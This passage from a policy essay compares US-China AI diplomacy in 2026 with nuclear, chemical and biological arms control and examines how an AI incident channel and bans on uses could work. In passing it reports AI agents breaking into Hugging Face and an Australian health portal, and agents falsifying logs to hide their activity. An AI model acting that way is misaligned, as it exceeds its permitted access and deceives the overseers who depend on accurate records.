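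The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, with the United States destroying its bombs first and governments working out controls afterwards. He also refused to give up the veto. At the end of 1946 a UN commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme, and Soviet scientists tested a bomb in 1949.

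The difficulty with Baruch's plan was its sequence. The Soviets would have exposed and frozen their programme while the Americans still had bombs. Even if the Americans then kept their promise to give up the bombs, they would know how to build more and the Soviets would not. Stalin might well have refused any plan, but a leading country's offer to give up its advantage once everyone else has submitted to inspection isn't very attractive to a country that thinks it can catch up in three or four years. The United States has no comparable monopoly in AI, so Washington would be offering less and asking for less. A Chinese official would still recognise the sequence of inspection first and concessions later.

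American and Soviet diplomats had more success when they worked together to stop other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, let countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 keep their weapons and required all others to promise never to acquire any. Five countries qualified to keep theirs, including China, which had tested its first bomb in 1964. In return, the five promised to negotiate towards disarmament and to help with peaceful nuclear technology. The treaty preserved their advantage over other countries but barely changed the balance among the five.

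Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that the other members use nuclear material peacefully. The agency monitors more than 700 declared facilities, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). A state reports how much material it has and where. Inspectors then count and weigh containers, take samples, and check seals and cameras. They visit every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly someone could turn the material into a bomb. Baker reports that they aim for a 90–95% chance of detecting a diversion of the most sensitive material, which they can achieve by checking only a sample. For example, if a state had taken material from 5% of a large stock of containers, checking $n$ containers at random would miss the theft with probability $0.95^n$, so 45 checks would give a 90% chance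 of finding it.

No state is known to have tried to take a bomb's worth of material from a plant under these comprehensive safeguards. Governments that wanted a bomb usually built secret plants instead, and the original safeguards gave inspectors little power to look for them. Iran, Libya and Syria built secret facilities that inspectors missed, as did Iraq, which came close to a weapon by the early 1990s. Governments then negotiated the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors follow up suspicions at undeclared sites, usually with tips from national intelligence agencies. Baker found no known major failure under the stronger rules but notes that they are nearly untested, because almost no state has pursued a weapon while bound by them.

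The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) took decades to acquire its inspection powers. Its model agreement for inspections came thirteen years after its founding, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out, and the Additional Protocol took about 25 more years. AI developers would change their methods many times in such a period.

The NPT is still in force, but India, Israel and Pakistan never joined and built bombs, while North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. An exiled opposition group exposed Iran's nuclear programme in 2002, and sanctions and long negotiations led to a 2015 agreement that limited the programme under close inspection. Inspectors had been confirming Iran's compliance, but the United States still left the agreement in 2018. Wasil and colleagues describe how Iran then reduced its compliance as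 American sanctions tightened.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes how many researchers see advanced chips as AI's equivalent of uranium and plutonium, because both are scarce physical inputs. The comparison works for building a model but not for controlling it afterwards. Someone who steals eight kilograms of plutonium has enough for perhaps one bomb, whereas someone who steals a model's weights can copy them without limit. Once a developer has published the weights, they can no longer be secured at all. A system that gave the United States and China privileges other countries lacked could still appeal to both governments, since they would have to restrain others more than themselves.

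The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, more than two thirds of them Soviet. The Soviet Union accepted the larger cut partly because American missiles in Europe could reach its territory within minutes, while its own missiles of this range could not reach the United States.

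Each country listed its missiles and sites, and the other sent inspectors to check. The inspectors visited only declared sites, where they mostly counted and measured with a tape. Satellites and spies had to find anything undeclared. These inspections became the model for the START treaties, which reduced long-range weapons from the 1990s on. Baker finds that every strong inspection system in nuclear arms control grew out of a weaker one. He thinks governments could do the same with AI, starting with a limited system that they can expand quickly if the political will appears.

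Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, as planned. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of having tested a banned missile, which Russia denied, and in 2019 the United States withdrew from the treaty. It withdrew partly because of China, which had never joined. In 2017 the head of US Pacific Command told Congress that about 95% of China's missile force would have violated the treaty if China had been a member. An agreement between two rivals loses value when a third country builds what they have given up. With AI, the third party might be a state or an unsupervised company.

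The comparison between missiles and AI models also fails when it comes to verifying destruction. Inspectors could watch workers crush or burn a missile and know that there was one fewer, but if they watched a laboratory delete a dangerous model, they would not know whether copies existed elsewhere.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range forces, expired in February 2026. Russia had halted inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation in 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. In *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn't*, Albertson (2026) writes that the treaty was a "hollow shell" in its final years. He would build the next one around inspections and exchanges of information instead of numerical limits. Such a treaty would resemble the AI deal that Daley considers, in which the two countries declare large training runs but don't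 cap them.

### Two bans, with and without inspectors

The sceptics' strongest example is the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975 and bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has no inspectors and no formal way to verify compliance. A government that suspects another of breaking the treaty can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

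The Soviet government signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, then expanded a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. American officials suspected the truth, but they learned the programme's scale only when senior scientists defected, starting in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, acknowledged the programme in 1992. The United States had given up its own offensive programme in 1969 and didn't restart it, so for about two decades only the United States complied.

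In the 1990s governments tried to add verification to the Biological Weapons Convention. The American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against it for fear of losing trade secrets, and in 2001 the Bush administration rejected the draft protocol. AI companies would have even more reason for that fear, because a model is easier to steal than a drug factory's know-how.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has 193 members and its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Like AI, chemistry is a large civilian industry whose products can be used for weapons. The convention therefore lists chemicals of concern and sets production thresholds for them. For the most common ones, a government must declare any plant making more than 30 tonnes a year, and inspectors may visit any plant making more than 200 tonnes. Plant managers can cover equipment unrelated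 to the inspection. By 2023 inspectors had verified the destruction of all declared stockpiles, about 72,000 tonnes.

Inspectors didn't stop every violation. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, handed over the stockpile it had declared and went on using chemical weapons, so the other members suspended some of its rights. In 2018 Britain accused Russia of using a nerve agent against a former spy in Salisbury, months after Russia had declared its stockpile destroyed. The convention also lets a member demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of another's suspect site, but Baker and colleagues point out that no member has ever done so. Governments may fear being challenged in return, or they may not want to reveal what they know.

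Wasil and colleagues conclude from cases like these that robust verification is essential. The contrast between the two bans supports this, but less strongly than it seems to, because the bans were also agreed in different circumstances. By the time of the chemical ban, the Cold War was over and the countries with the largest stockpiles already wanted to get rid of ageing weapons they considered of little military use. The biological ban came in the middle of the Cold War, when Soviet leaders believed, apparently wrongly, that the Americans were cheating too. Inspectors would have made Biopreparat harder to hide, but the Soviet government of the time might have refused to sign a treaty that required them.

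The National Institute for Public Policy cites Soviet nuclear agreements as a precedent for the cheating it expects from China. The biological programme would have been a better example, because Soviet leaders cheated most where cheating was hardest to detect. Baker finds that neither superpower is widely thought to have kept strategic forces far above the limits of any ratified, monitored agreement. Under the three treaties with extensive inspections (INF, START I and New START), he counts only one government allegation of serious, secret cheating, the American charge about the Russian missile.

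### China's refusal of nuclear limits

China joined none of the American-Soviet treaties, and its record on other arms agreements is mixed. It denounced the 1963 ban on nuclear tests above ground as a fraud and tested its first bomb the next year. It criticised the NPT as discriminatory before joining in 1992 as one of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states. In 1996 it signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty after completing a last series of tests, but it hasn't ratified the treaty. It has also joined the chemical and biological weapons conventions. Chinese leaders, like those of most nuclear powers, have tended to accept a limit once it no longer prevented them from doing what they wanted.

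China has repeatedly refused to join nuclear limits with the United States and Russia, arguing that its forces are far smaller than theirs (The Star, *US unlikely to convince China to join new nuclear arms control agreement*, 2026). It has roughly 600 warheads, while the American and Russian military stockpiles have about 4,000 each. Tong Zhao, an expert on Chinese nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment, said at a briefing that China has little incentive to change its position. American actions against Venezuela, Iran and Greenland have reduced the international pressure on China, and some countries might even see its nuclear build-up as a useful counterweight.

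The gap in warhead numbers is shrinking. *Washington should pursue trilateral arms control* (Kroenig and Marine, 2026) cites a projection that China could have 1,500 warheads by 2035 to argue for three-way talks. New START allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, so China could have accepted the same ceiling and still expanded for years. The size of its forces therefore can't fully explain why it didn't. Inspection probably matters more. A small arsenal survives a surprise attack mainly because the attacker doesn't know where all of it is, and a treaty like New START would require China to disclose those locations.

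China says it refuses nuclear limits because it is behind, whereas the National Institute for Public Policy treats being behind in AI as a reason for China to want limits. Both positions can make sense, because limits affect the weaker side in different ways.

| Kind of limit | Example | What it does to a country that is behind |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed unequal ratio | Washington Naval Treaty | Keeps it behind |
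| Freeze at current numbers | SALT I launchers | Keeps the existing gap |
| Equal ceiling | New START | Lets it catch up to the ceiling |
| Complete ban | INF Treaty | Removes the gap in that weapon |
| Two classes of state | NPT | Depends on which class it joins |

A cap on the size of training runs would impose the same limit on both countries. If negotiators set it near the size of the largest American runs, Chinese laboratories could catch up while American ones waited, which gives Beijing a reason to support the cap and American sceptics a reason to oppose it. Beijing might also view inspections differently than it does in nuclear talks, because the country that leads in AI has the most valuable secrets for inspectors to discover. China would still have things to hide, including the number and origin of its advanced chips.

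There is little sign so far that Chinese officials see American proposals as an opportunity. Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, said that they "naturally" regard any American initiative to limit a capability as a trap, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Zhao's *MAD problem* similarly describes Chinese strategists as generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior party. This suspicion would be an obstacle to a cap even if its numbers favoured China, because strategists who expect a trick will look for one in the terms.

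Chinese experts are more open to measures that don't limit weapons. According to The Cipher Brief's *After New START*, Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, told a Senate committee in February 2026 that Chinese participants in unofficial talks seemed very interested in discussing nuclear risks, better communications and hotlines. She thinks such conversations could eventually lead to talks about limits.

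### What arms control negotiators expect

In autumn 2026, Jeremie and Edouard Harris published "Arms control negotiators think there won't be a U.S.-China AI treaty", an analysis based on interviews with leading negotiators. The brothers founded Gladstone AI, which wrote a report on catastrophic AI risk for the US government in 2024. Shapira, who interviewed them on his podcast *Doom Debates*, summarised them as saying that a treaty won't happen if things continue as they are.

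Jeremie Harris told Shapira that a treaty is a "non-starter" because the Senate would have to ratify it and nobody yet has the technology to verify with confidence that China has stopped a given kind of AI work. Although he has a reputation as a China hawk, Harris is not against a deal. In July, NonZero's *The coming US-China rapprochement* quoted him as saying that a treaty with China was starting to look like something that would "have to be on the table". He now expects Trump and Xi to negotiate an agreement directly after a deadly AI disaster, such as a month-long power failure that kills two million people.

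The history of arms agreements supports doubts about verification more than doubts about winning Senate approval. The SALT I interim agreement didn't need a two-thirds Senate vote because it was an executive agreement, which Congress approved. An AI agreement could take the same route.

His expectation that a disaster would bring the leaders together also has a precedent, although in that case a near miss was enough. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened both superpowers, and by the following August they had set up a hotline and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests, which the Senate approved by 80 votes to 19. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, which opposes binding commitments on AI, values the hotline for communication in a crisis and not for producing treaties, but the same crisis led to both the hotline and the test ban, which were agreed within seven weeks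 of each other.

But the test ban covered only explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each country could already detect from a distance. Kennedy and Khrushchev left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on inspections, and both countries went on testing underground for decades. After an AI disaster, Trump and Xi would likewise have to work with whatever means of checking existed at the time, which is why the Harris brothers want the United States to prepare its enforcement tools now.

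## Official talks and the incident channel

The leaders of the United States and China discussed AI at three summits between May and November 2026. So far they have agreed to keep talking and to warn each other of serious incidents, but most of the warning system is not yet in place.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Biden and Xi agreed near San Francisco in November 2023 to start government talks on AI, and delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the Americans, according to Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024).

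Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, July 2026) calls the meeting a mismatch because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. The Americans complained about misuse of AI by China, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The meeting produced no joint statement or shared project.

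In August 2024 the two governments agreed to arrange a second round of talks, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*, but they never held it. A member of the outgoing administration told the Los Angeles Times that they had urged Trump's team to take over the dialogue, but that the team was not "particularly interested". Trump's return ended the Geneva talks, but Biden's officials had already let eight months pass without a second meeting.

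Anthropic's new Mythos model revived the talks. The company withheld it from public release in spring 2026 because hackers could have exploited it, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. The Los Angeles Times reported that alarm about Mythos in both capitals led officials to explore an emergency channel before Trump visited Beijing in May. Afterwards, Trump told Fox News that it was "a little hard" to put on guardrails while competing, though he also said he wanted some.

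On 19 May, Guo Jiakun announced for Beijing that the two presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House had not formally announced a dialogue by then. Its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit opened with a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" and deals for American business.

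On 20 September, Bessent and He Lifeng met at JPMorgan Chase's New York headquarters to discuss trade and AI (The Korea Times, *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI*, 2026). China's Commerce Ministry considers this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on an "incident line" and wanted protocols for the main dangers, such as uncontrollable agents (*US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*).

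Scott Bessent and He Lifeng, who mainly negotiate tariffs, have replaced the diplomats and security officials who met in Geneva. They meet often and report to their presidents, which should help them get decisions, but a trade dispute could now interrupt talks about AI accidents.

Xi's three-day visit to Washington followed. The White House published its account late on 25 September, and the Chinese ministries issued theirs over the next few days.

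| | White House | Chinese ministries |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | AI dialogue between governments |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For AI-related incidents |
| Next session | By November | Before the end of November |
| Choice of words | Both sides agreed to say "SI" | China "respects the US side's wording" |

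The two versions differ only in the name. China's Foreign Ministry said it "attaches importance" to the American position on the term, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, but its spokesman kept saying "artificial intelligence". The disagreement about the term is trivial, but both sides also wrote down very little, which matters more. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each government would tell the other.

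Trump may have preferred it that way. Before the summit he wrote that he wanted to leave SI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). At a briefing on 28 September, a foreign reporter asked Guo whether China had adopted the narrower American approach in place of its own broader one, which included ethical rules and procedures for human control. Guo repeated China's preference for the United Nations, Sputnik's Chinese service reports. He also called the dialogue with Washington an "important pathway", according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

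By 10 November the two governments were still "establishing" the channel, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. In its readout, China promised more cooperation on AI and drug control but announced no new AI mechanism, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said the next day that the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, though VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this.

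It is unclear whether the session due by the end of November took place. On 21 November the Taiwanese outlet United Daily News reported that the two sides had confirmed it for the 27th (*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, "China-US AI dialogue takes the stage"), but no account of a meeting on that date seems to have appeared by 5 December. Bessent and He may have met quietly, but both governments described their September session within four days, so a postponement seems somewhat more likely. The trade officials kept to their schedule. A working group on agriculture met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, and the Commerce Ministry reported on the meeting the next day, according to World Journal's *川普喊做更多事*.

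More is known about the intended agenda for November. People involved in the Chinese negotiations told Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, that time had been short in September and that the two sides had left specific issues for November. In Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the November China-US AI dialogue will discuss"), the account lists a common definition of "major risk", rules for reporting incidents, and a larger voice for China and other countries. The presidents can next take this up at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

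### How an incident channel would work

A government can use an incident channel to share only what it knows, and the developer or the victim will usually be the one who notices that a model has done something dangerous. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system that requires major AI companies to report serious incidents (VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*).

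Existing rules set very different reporting deadlines. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 give operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report a serious cybersecurity incident, and most other network operators four hours. California's SB 53 gives AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. If an American company noticed a break-in after a week, as OpenAI did with Hugging Face, and then took the full 15 days to report it, California's government would learn of the break-in 22 days after it began, and the federal government would learn later still.

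Once a government detects an incident, it has to decide whether to call the other. Triolo suggests that the trigger could be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A Chinese version of the Hugging Face break-in would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's, because the damage was small. A low threshold also brings false alarms, and officials who receive warnings every week may stop reading them carefully.

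Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The channel suits accidents much better, because a government won't report an attack by its own hackers and may not want to admit an attack by criminals in its country. The victim could still use the channel to ask for an explanation.

No public statement identifies who would staff the channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Triolo thinks it would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. Treasury and Commerce Ministry officials can arrange a dialogue, but if an incident happened overnight, they probably would not know whether unusual traffic came from a runaway model. Sisson says an incident touching nuclear command systems should reach the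 two presidents quickly, so the staff would also need a rule for alerting people at any hour.

What the caller discloses decides whether the call does any good. Imagine that an intrusion from American networks hits a Chinese power company and Washington calls to say it was an accident. A government that had ordered the attack might say the same. If Beijing starts with a probability $q$ that the attack was deliberate, and a guilty government would send this message with probability $g$ and an innocent one with probability $a$, then after the call Beijing should believe that the attack was deliberate with probability

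$$\frac{qg}{qg+(1-q)a}$$

With the invented values $q = 0.5$, $a = 0.9$ and $g = 0.6$, the call lowers Beijing's suspicion from 50% to 40%, which seems too small a drop to justify a hotline. If the message includes technical records that a guilty government could convincingly fake only one time in ten, $g$ is 0.1 and suspicion falls to 10%.

Such records are awkward to share because they might show how the model broke in, which would also help the other side's hackers. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required companies to report flaws in their products to a ministry within 48 hours. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that this probably contributed to Chinese state hackers' growing use of undisclosed flaws. American officials would hesitate to send Beijing a working example of an attack. Triolo therefore expects that how long the channel lasts will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.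 The records may also be wrong. According to VOA, Reuters reported that nearly 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face break-in and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. A government could unknowingly pass on a false account because a model had deceived the company that supplied it.

With the same numbers and good records, hearing nothing would raise Beijing's suspicion to 90%, because Beijing expects an innocent government to call. But an innocent government would also be silent if it didn't yet know about the accident. So if two governments set up a channel without fast domestic reporting, they could become more suspicious of each other in the first days of an accident than if they had no channel.

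The last stage is what happens after the call. The sender might promise to shut the model down, the receiver might block certain traffic and hold off on retaliation, and engineers on both sides might share what they find until the intrusion stops. Neither government has published anything about this stage. Yuyuan Tantian's list for November includes deadlines, the information to share and the consequences of failing to report, but it doesn't say what those consequences should be. A government that feared punishment for a late report might not report at all.

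### Hotlines, naval rules and notification centres

During the Cuban missile crisis, a long message from Khrushchev took about twelve hours to reach Kennedy in readable form. The two governments opened a hotline in August 1963 to cut that delay. They used a teletype line rather than a telephone because leaders speaking through interpreters under pressure could misunderstand each other. Each side wrote in its own language, and operators sent test messages around the clock to make sure the line worked.

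The hotline's best-known early use is close to what an AI channel would be for. In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, in what Israel said was a mistake. Lyndon Johnson sent carrier aircraft towards the ship and used the hotline to tell Moscow that they were only going to investigate, because Soviet commanders could see the aircraft but could not tell why they had been sent. A message about a runaway model would also explain activity that the other side might misread, but the government sending it might know less about what the model was doing than Johnson knew about his aircraft.

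American and Soviet warships had been shadowing and sometimes bumping each other for years before the two countries signed the Incidents at Sea agreement in 1972. The navies agreed not to simulate attacks on each other's ships, to signal their manoeuvres and to give three to five days' notice of actions that might endanger shipping or aircraft. Naval officers met almost every year to go through complaints, mostly out of public view, and dangerous encounters became rarer. The agreement worked partly because the people who met commanded ships. An equivalent for AI would bring engineers from the laboratories to the meetings, but the American engineers work for private companies rather than the government.

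In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow. Staff there work day and night, sending standard notices about missile tests and treaty matters. Under New START alone, the United States and Russia exchanged more than 25,000 notifications. In 2013 the two countries agreed to use the centers for cyber incidents too, and in October 2016 the Obama administration used this channel to warn Russia about interference in the American election. Russia received the warning but continued to deny responsibility.

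These centres look like the best model for AI, mainly because routine messages keep both ends staffed and practised. A line reserved for catastrophes might go unused for years, and by then the people who had agreed on what counted as an incident would have moved to other jobs. Frequent notices about minor events would prevent this, but they would also regularly inform each side of the other's failures, and either country's intelligence services would object to that.

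The United States and China already have several hotlines, but their record is poor. Kurt Campbell, Biden's senior official for Asia, complained that calls on them had gone unanswered. When an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in April 2001, American diplomats spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials who would take their calls. China cancelled several sets of military talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in August 2022. In February 2023, after a US fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. Beijing refused, later saying that Washington had not created the right atmosphere.

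The refusals had different causes. In 2001 Chinese officials probably couldn't say anything until their superiors had settled on a position. In 2022 and 2023 China stayed silent to show displeasure. Chinese strategists have also suspected that reliable crisis lines would encourage American ships and aircraft to operate closer to China's coast, since an accident would then be less dangerous. Technical staff with standing permission to reply could prevent a delay like the one in 2001, but they wouldn't help if China's leaders had decided not to respond.

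Beijing may have less reason to ignore an AI warning than a call about Taiwan, because the warning could help it protect its own power grid. Military contacts have also recovered since 2023. The US and Chinese militaries held the annual session of their maritime safety agreement in Hawaii in November 2025 (Jiang, *China, US militaries maintain working-level contact*, 2025). In September 2026, the two governments agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

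The nearest precedent is less encouraging. In 2015 Obama and Xi agreed to hold ministerial talks on cybercrime, with a hotline for urgent cases, but the talks lapsed during Trump's first term. The AI dialogue depends on trade relations, which are unsettled again. The current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and in late November Washington announced plans for new tariffs, including a 20% tariff on China (VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026)).

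### Exchange or negotiation

People who favour the dialogue disagree about how much to expect from it. MacCarthy and Schonander want a modest technical exchange in which the two governments negotiate nothing. Specialists could compare methods without a mandate from their leaders, and neither side would have to make concessions or commitments that need checking, which makes the proposal attractive after Geneva. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the limited results of September may already be close to the most that relations allow, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

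Gilad Abiri, a legal scholar writing for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, proposes in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("The China-US AI dialogue: what to discuss next") that the talks next cover what developers must do before they release a system. Such duties might prevent the trouble that an incident channel deals with only after it happens. But they would require the United States to turn its voluntary reviews into law, and there is little sign that the Trump administration wants to.

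A Chinese expert featured in the newsletter AI Safety in China takes a middle position. She wants the two countries to exchange incident reports and evaluation methods, and to discuss a short list of severe dangers, including loss of control over AI and its use in nuclear command. She makes reciprocity a condition, saying China would not accept "being folded passively" into compliance frameworks that Washington alone had defined. She also warns against using AI security as a general excuse to restrict civilian and open-source AI.

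Her worry about American definitions has some basis, although Beijing is partly responsible. According to a commentary from Tsinghua CISS, an international security centre at Tsinghua University, China has not set out a clear public agenda for the dialogue, so the United States has shaped many of the proposed items. Sun Chenghao, a fellow at the centre, suggests adding AI's effects on society, such as youth unemployment, and discussing chip exports in separate meetings. Keeping chips separate seems sensible, since the chip dispute helped to sour the Geneva talks. But if jobs are added, officials could spend a day on them and never get to defining an incident.

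Exchanging information through an incident channel involves some negotiation. The channel is useful only if each government expects the other to call, and that expectation is already a commitment, even if nobody signs it. The two sides have to negotiate thresholds and deadlines, but they could reasonably leave out limits on what companies may build, at least until the channel works.

Unofficial talks have done some of the groundwork. In November 2025 more than 30 Chinese and American participants met in Dubai for the thirteenth round of a dialogue on AI and security. They worked through scenarios to sort risks into tiers and compare what each side means by "loss of control", according to Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025). Officials could borrow those definitions, but they would still need agencies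 able to apply them. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that if leaders endorse cooperation but lack agencies that can evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise a response, they will get "a channel rather than a process". The problem is worse in Washington, where much of the senior staff can change every four years.

### Forums beyond the two governments

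A channel between Washington and Beijing would leave out most of the countries that an AI accident could hurt. VOA reported, for example, that Australia found an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The American and Chinese announcements would not oblige either country to warn a third.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue held its first session in Geneva in July 2026, open to all 193 member states and informed by the panel's first report (Brookings, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026). The panel can offer an account of the evidence that comes from neither an American nor a Chinese laboratory, which might help the American and Chinese governments agree on terms even though they distrust each other's experts. The panel cannot make companies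 show it unreleased models, so its reports are likely to lag behind the most advanced ones.

The United States was one of two countries that voted against the panel's membership in February 2026, while 117 voted in favour. At the November summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

That leaves little room for the proposal that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, made on 23 November. He asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Two rivals would find independent oversight the hardest part to arrange by themselves, and a UN body might serve as the neutral inspectorate that Coe and Vaynman suggest. But the International Atomic Energy Agency acquired its powers slowly,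 so a year seems very short even for governments that want such a body.

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

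Unlike a deal between presidents, the Paris Call reaches developers directly. OpenAI has now at least made a public promise about incidents like the Hugging Face break-in. A company can also send an alert without waiting for two foreign ministries to approve the wording. But the signatories set no deadlines and no common risk limits, so an outsider would struggle to show that one had broken its promise.

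Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation in July 2025, with Shanghai as its likely seat, and by September 2026 China had set up an international body for AI cooperation. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). Chinese state media and commentators said this success had frightened Washington into seeking talks. The alarm over Mythos, which came two months earlier, is a better explanation.

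Many of these partners are likely to use Chinese open-weight models. China could use its own organisation to send them safety updates, teach their regulators to test models and collect accident reports that would never reach an incident channel between Washington and Beijing. The organisation's meetings also help Chinese companies find customers and Chinese officials win votes at the UN, and American officials will probably judge it mainly by these benefits to China.

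## Bans on dangerous uses

Governments could agree never to use AI for certain purposes. Such a ban would leave both countries free to build the technology, whereas a ban on capability would stop them from having it at all.

Governments find bans on uses of AI easier to accept than limits on the technology itself. A government that signs such a ban keeps its laboratories, chips and weapons, admits no inspectors, and gives up only an act it may never have planned to commit. But the same system can stay in service for permitted purposes, so the other side cannot check compliance in advance by counting systems. It learns of a breach only when the act happens, if at all. This matters more when either government strongly wants to do what the ban forbids.

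### Nuclear launch

A ban on letting AI decide to use nuclear weapons has the best prospects, because both governments have already endorsed the principle. According to the White House, when Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also called for prudence in developing military AI, and China's official summary repeated the commitment on nuclear weapons, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. China had never said this before, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). Two months earlier, it had declined to endorse a declaration on military AI at a summit in Seoul.

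Neither the American nor the Chinese government seems to want software that can launch nuclear weapons. A leader who allowed it would be giving up the greatest power of the office. In 2019, however, two American analysts, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed an automated response system because faster missiles might leave a president too little time to decide. The Soviet Union built a similar system, Perimeter, to make sure it could retaliate if its leaders were dead, but apparently kept officers in the launch process.

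The 2024 statement by Biden and Xi covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the information behind it. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. If an AI had filtered the satellite data and marked the attack as confirmed, a human would still have decided, as Biden and Xi wanted, but he would have had little reason to doubt the report. American policy in 2022 went further and kept a human "in the loop" for actions critical to both informing and carrying out a president's decision. Chinese agreement to that wording would be a useful next step.

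Outsiders could not detect a breach, because the software would be inside each country's most secret systems. That is less worrying for this ban than for others, since each government has its own reasons to comply. The most likely cause of a breach is fear, because a government that expected a surprise attack on its leaders might automate its retaliation despite the ban.

### Military action without a human decision

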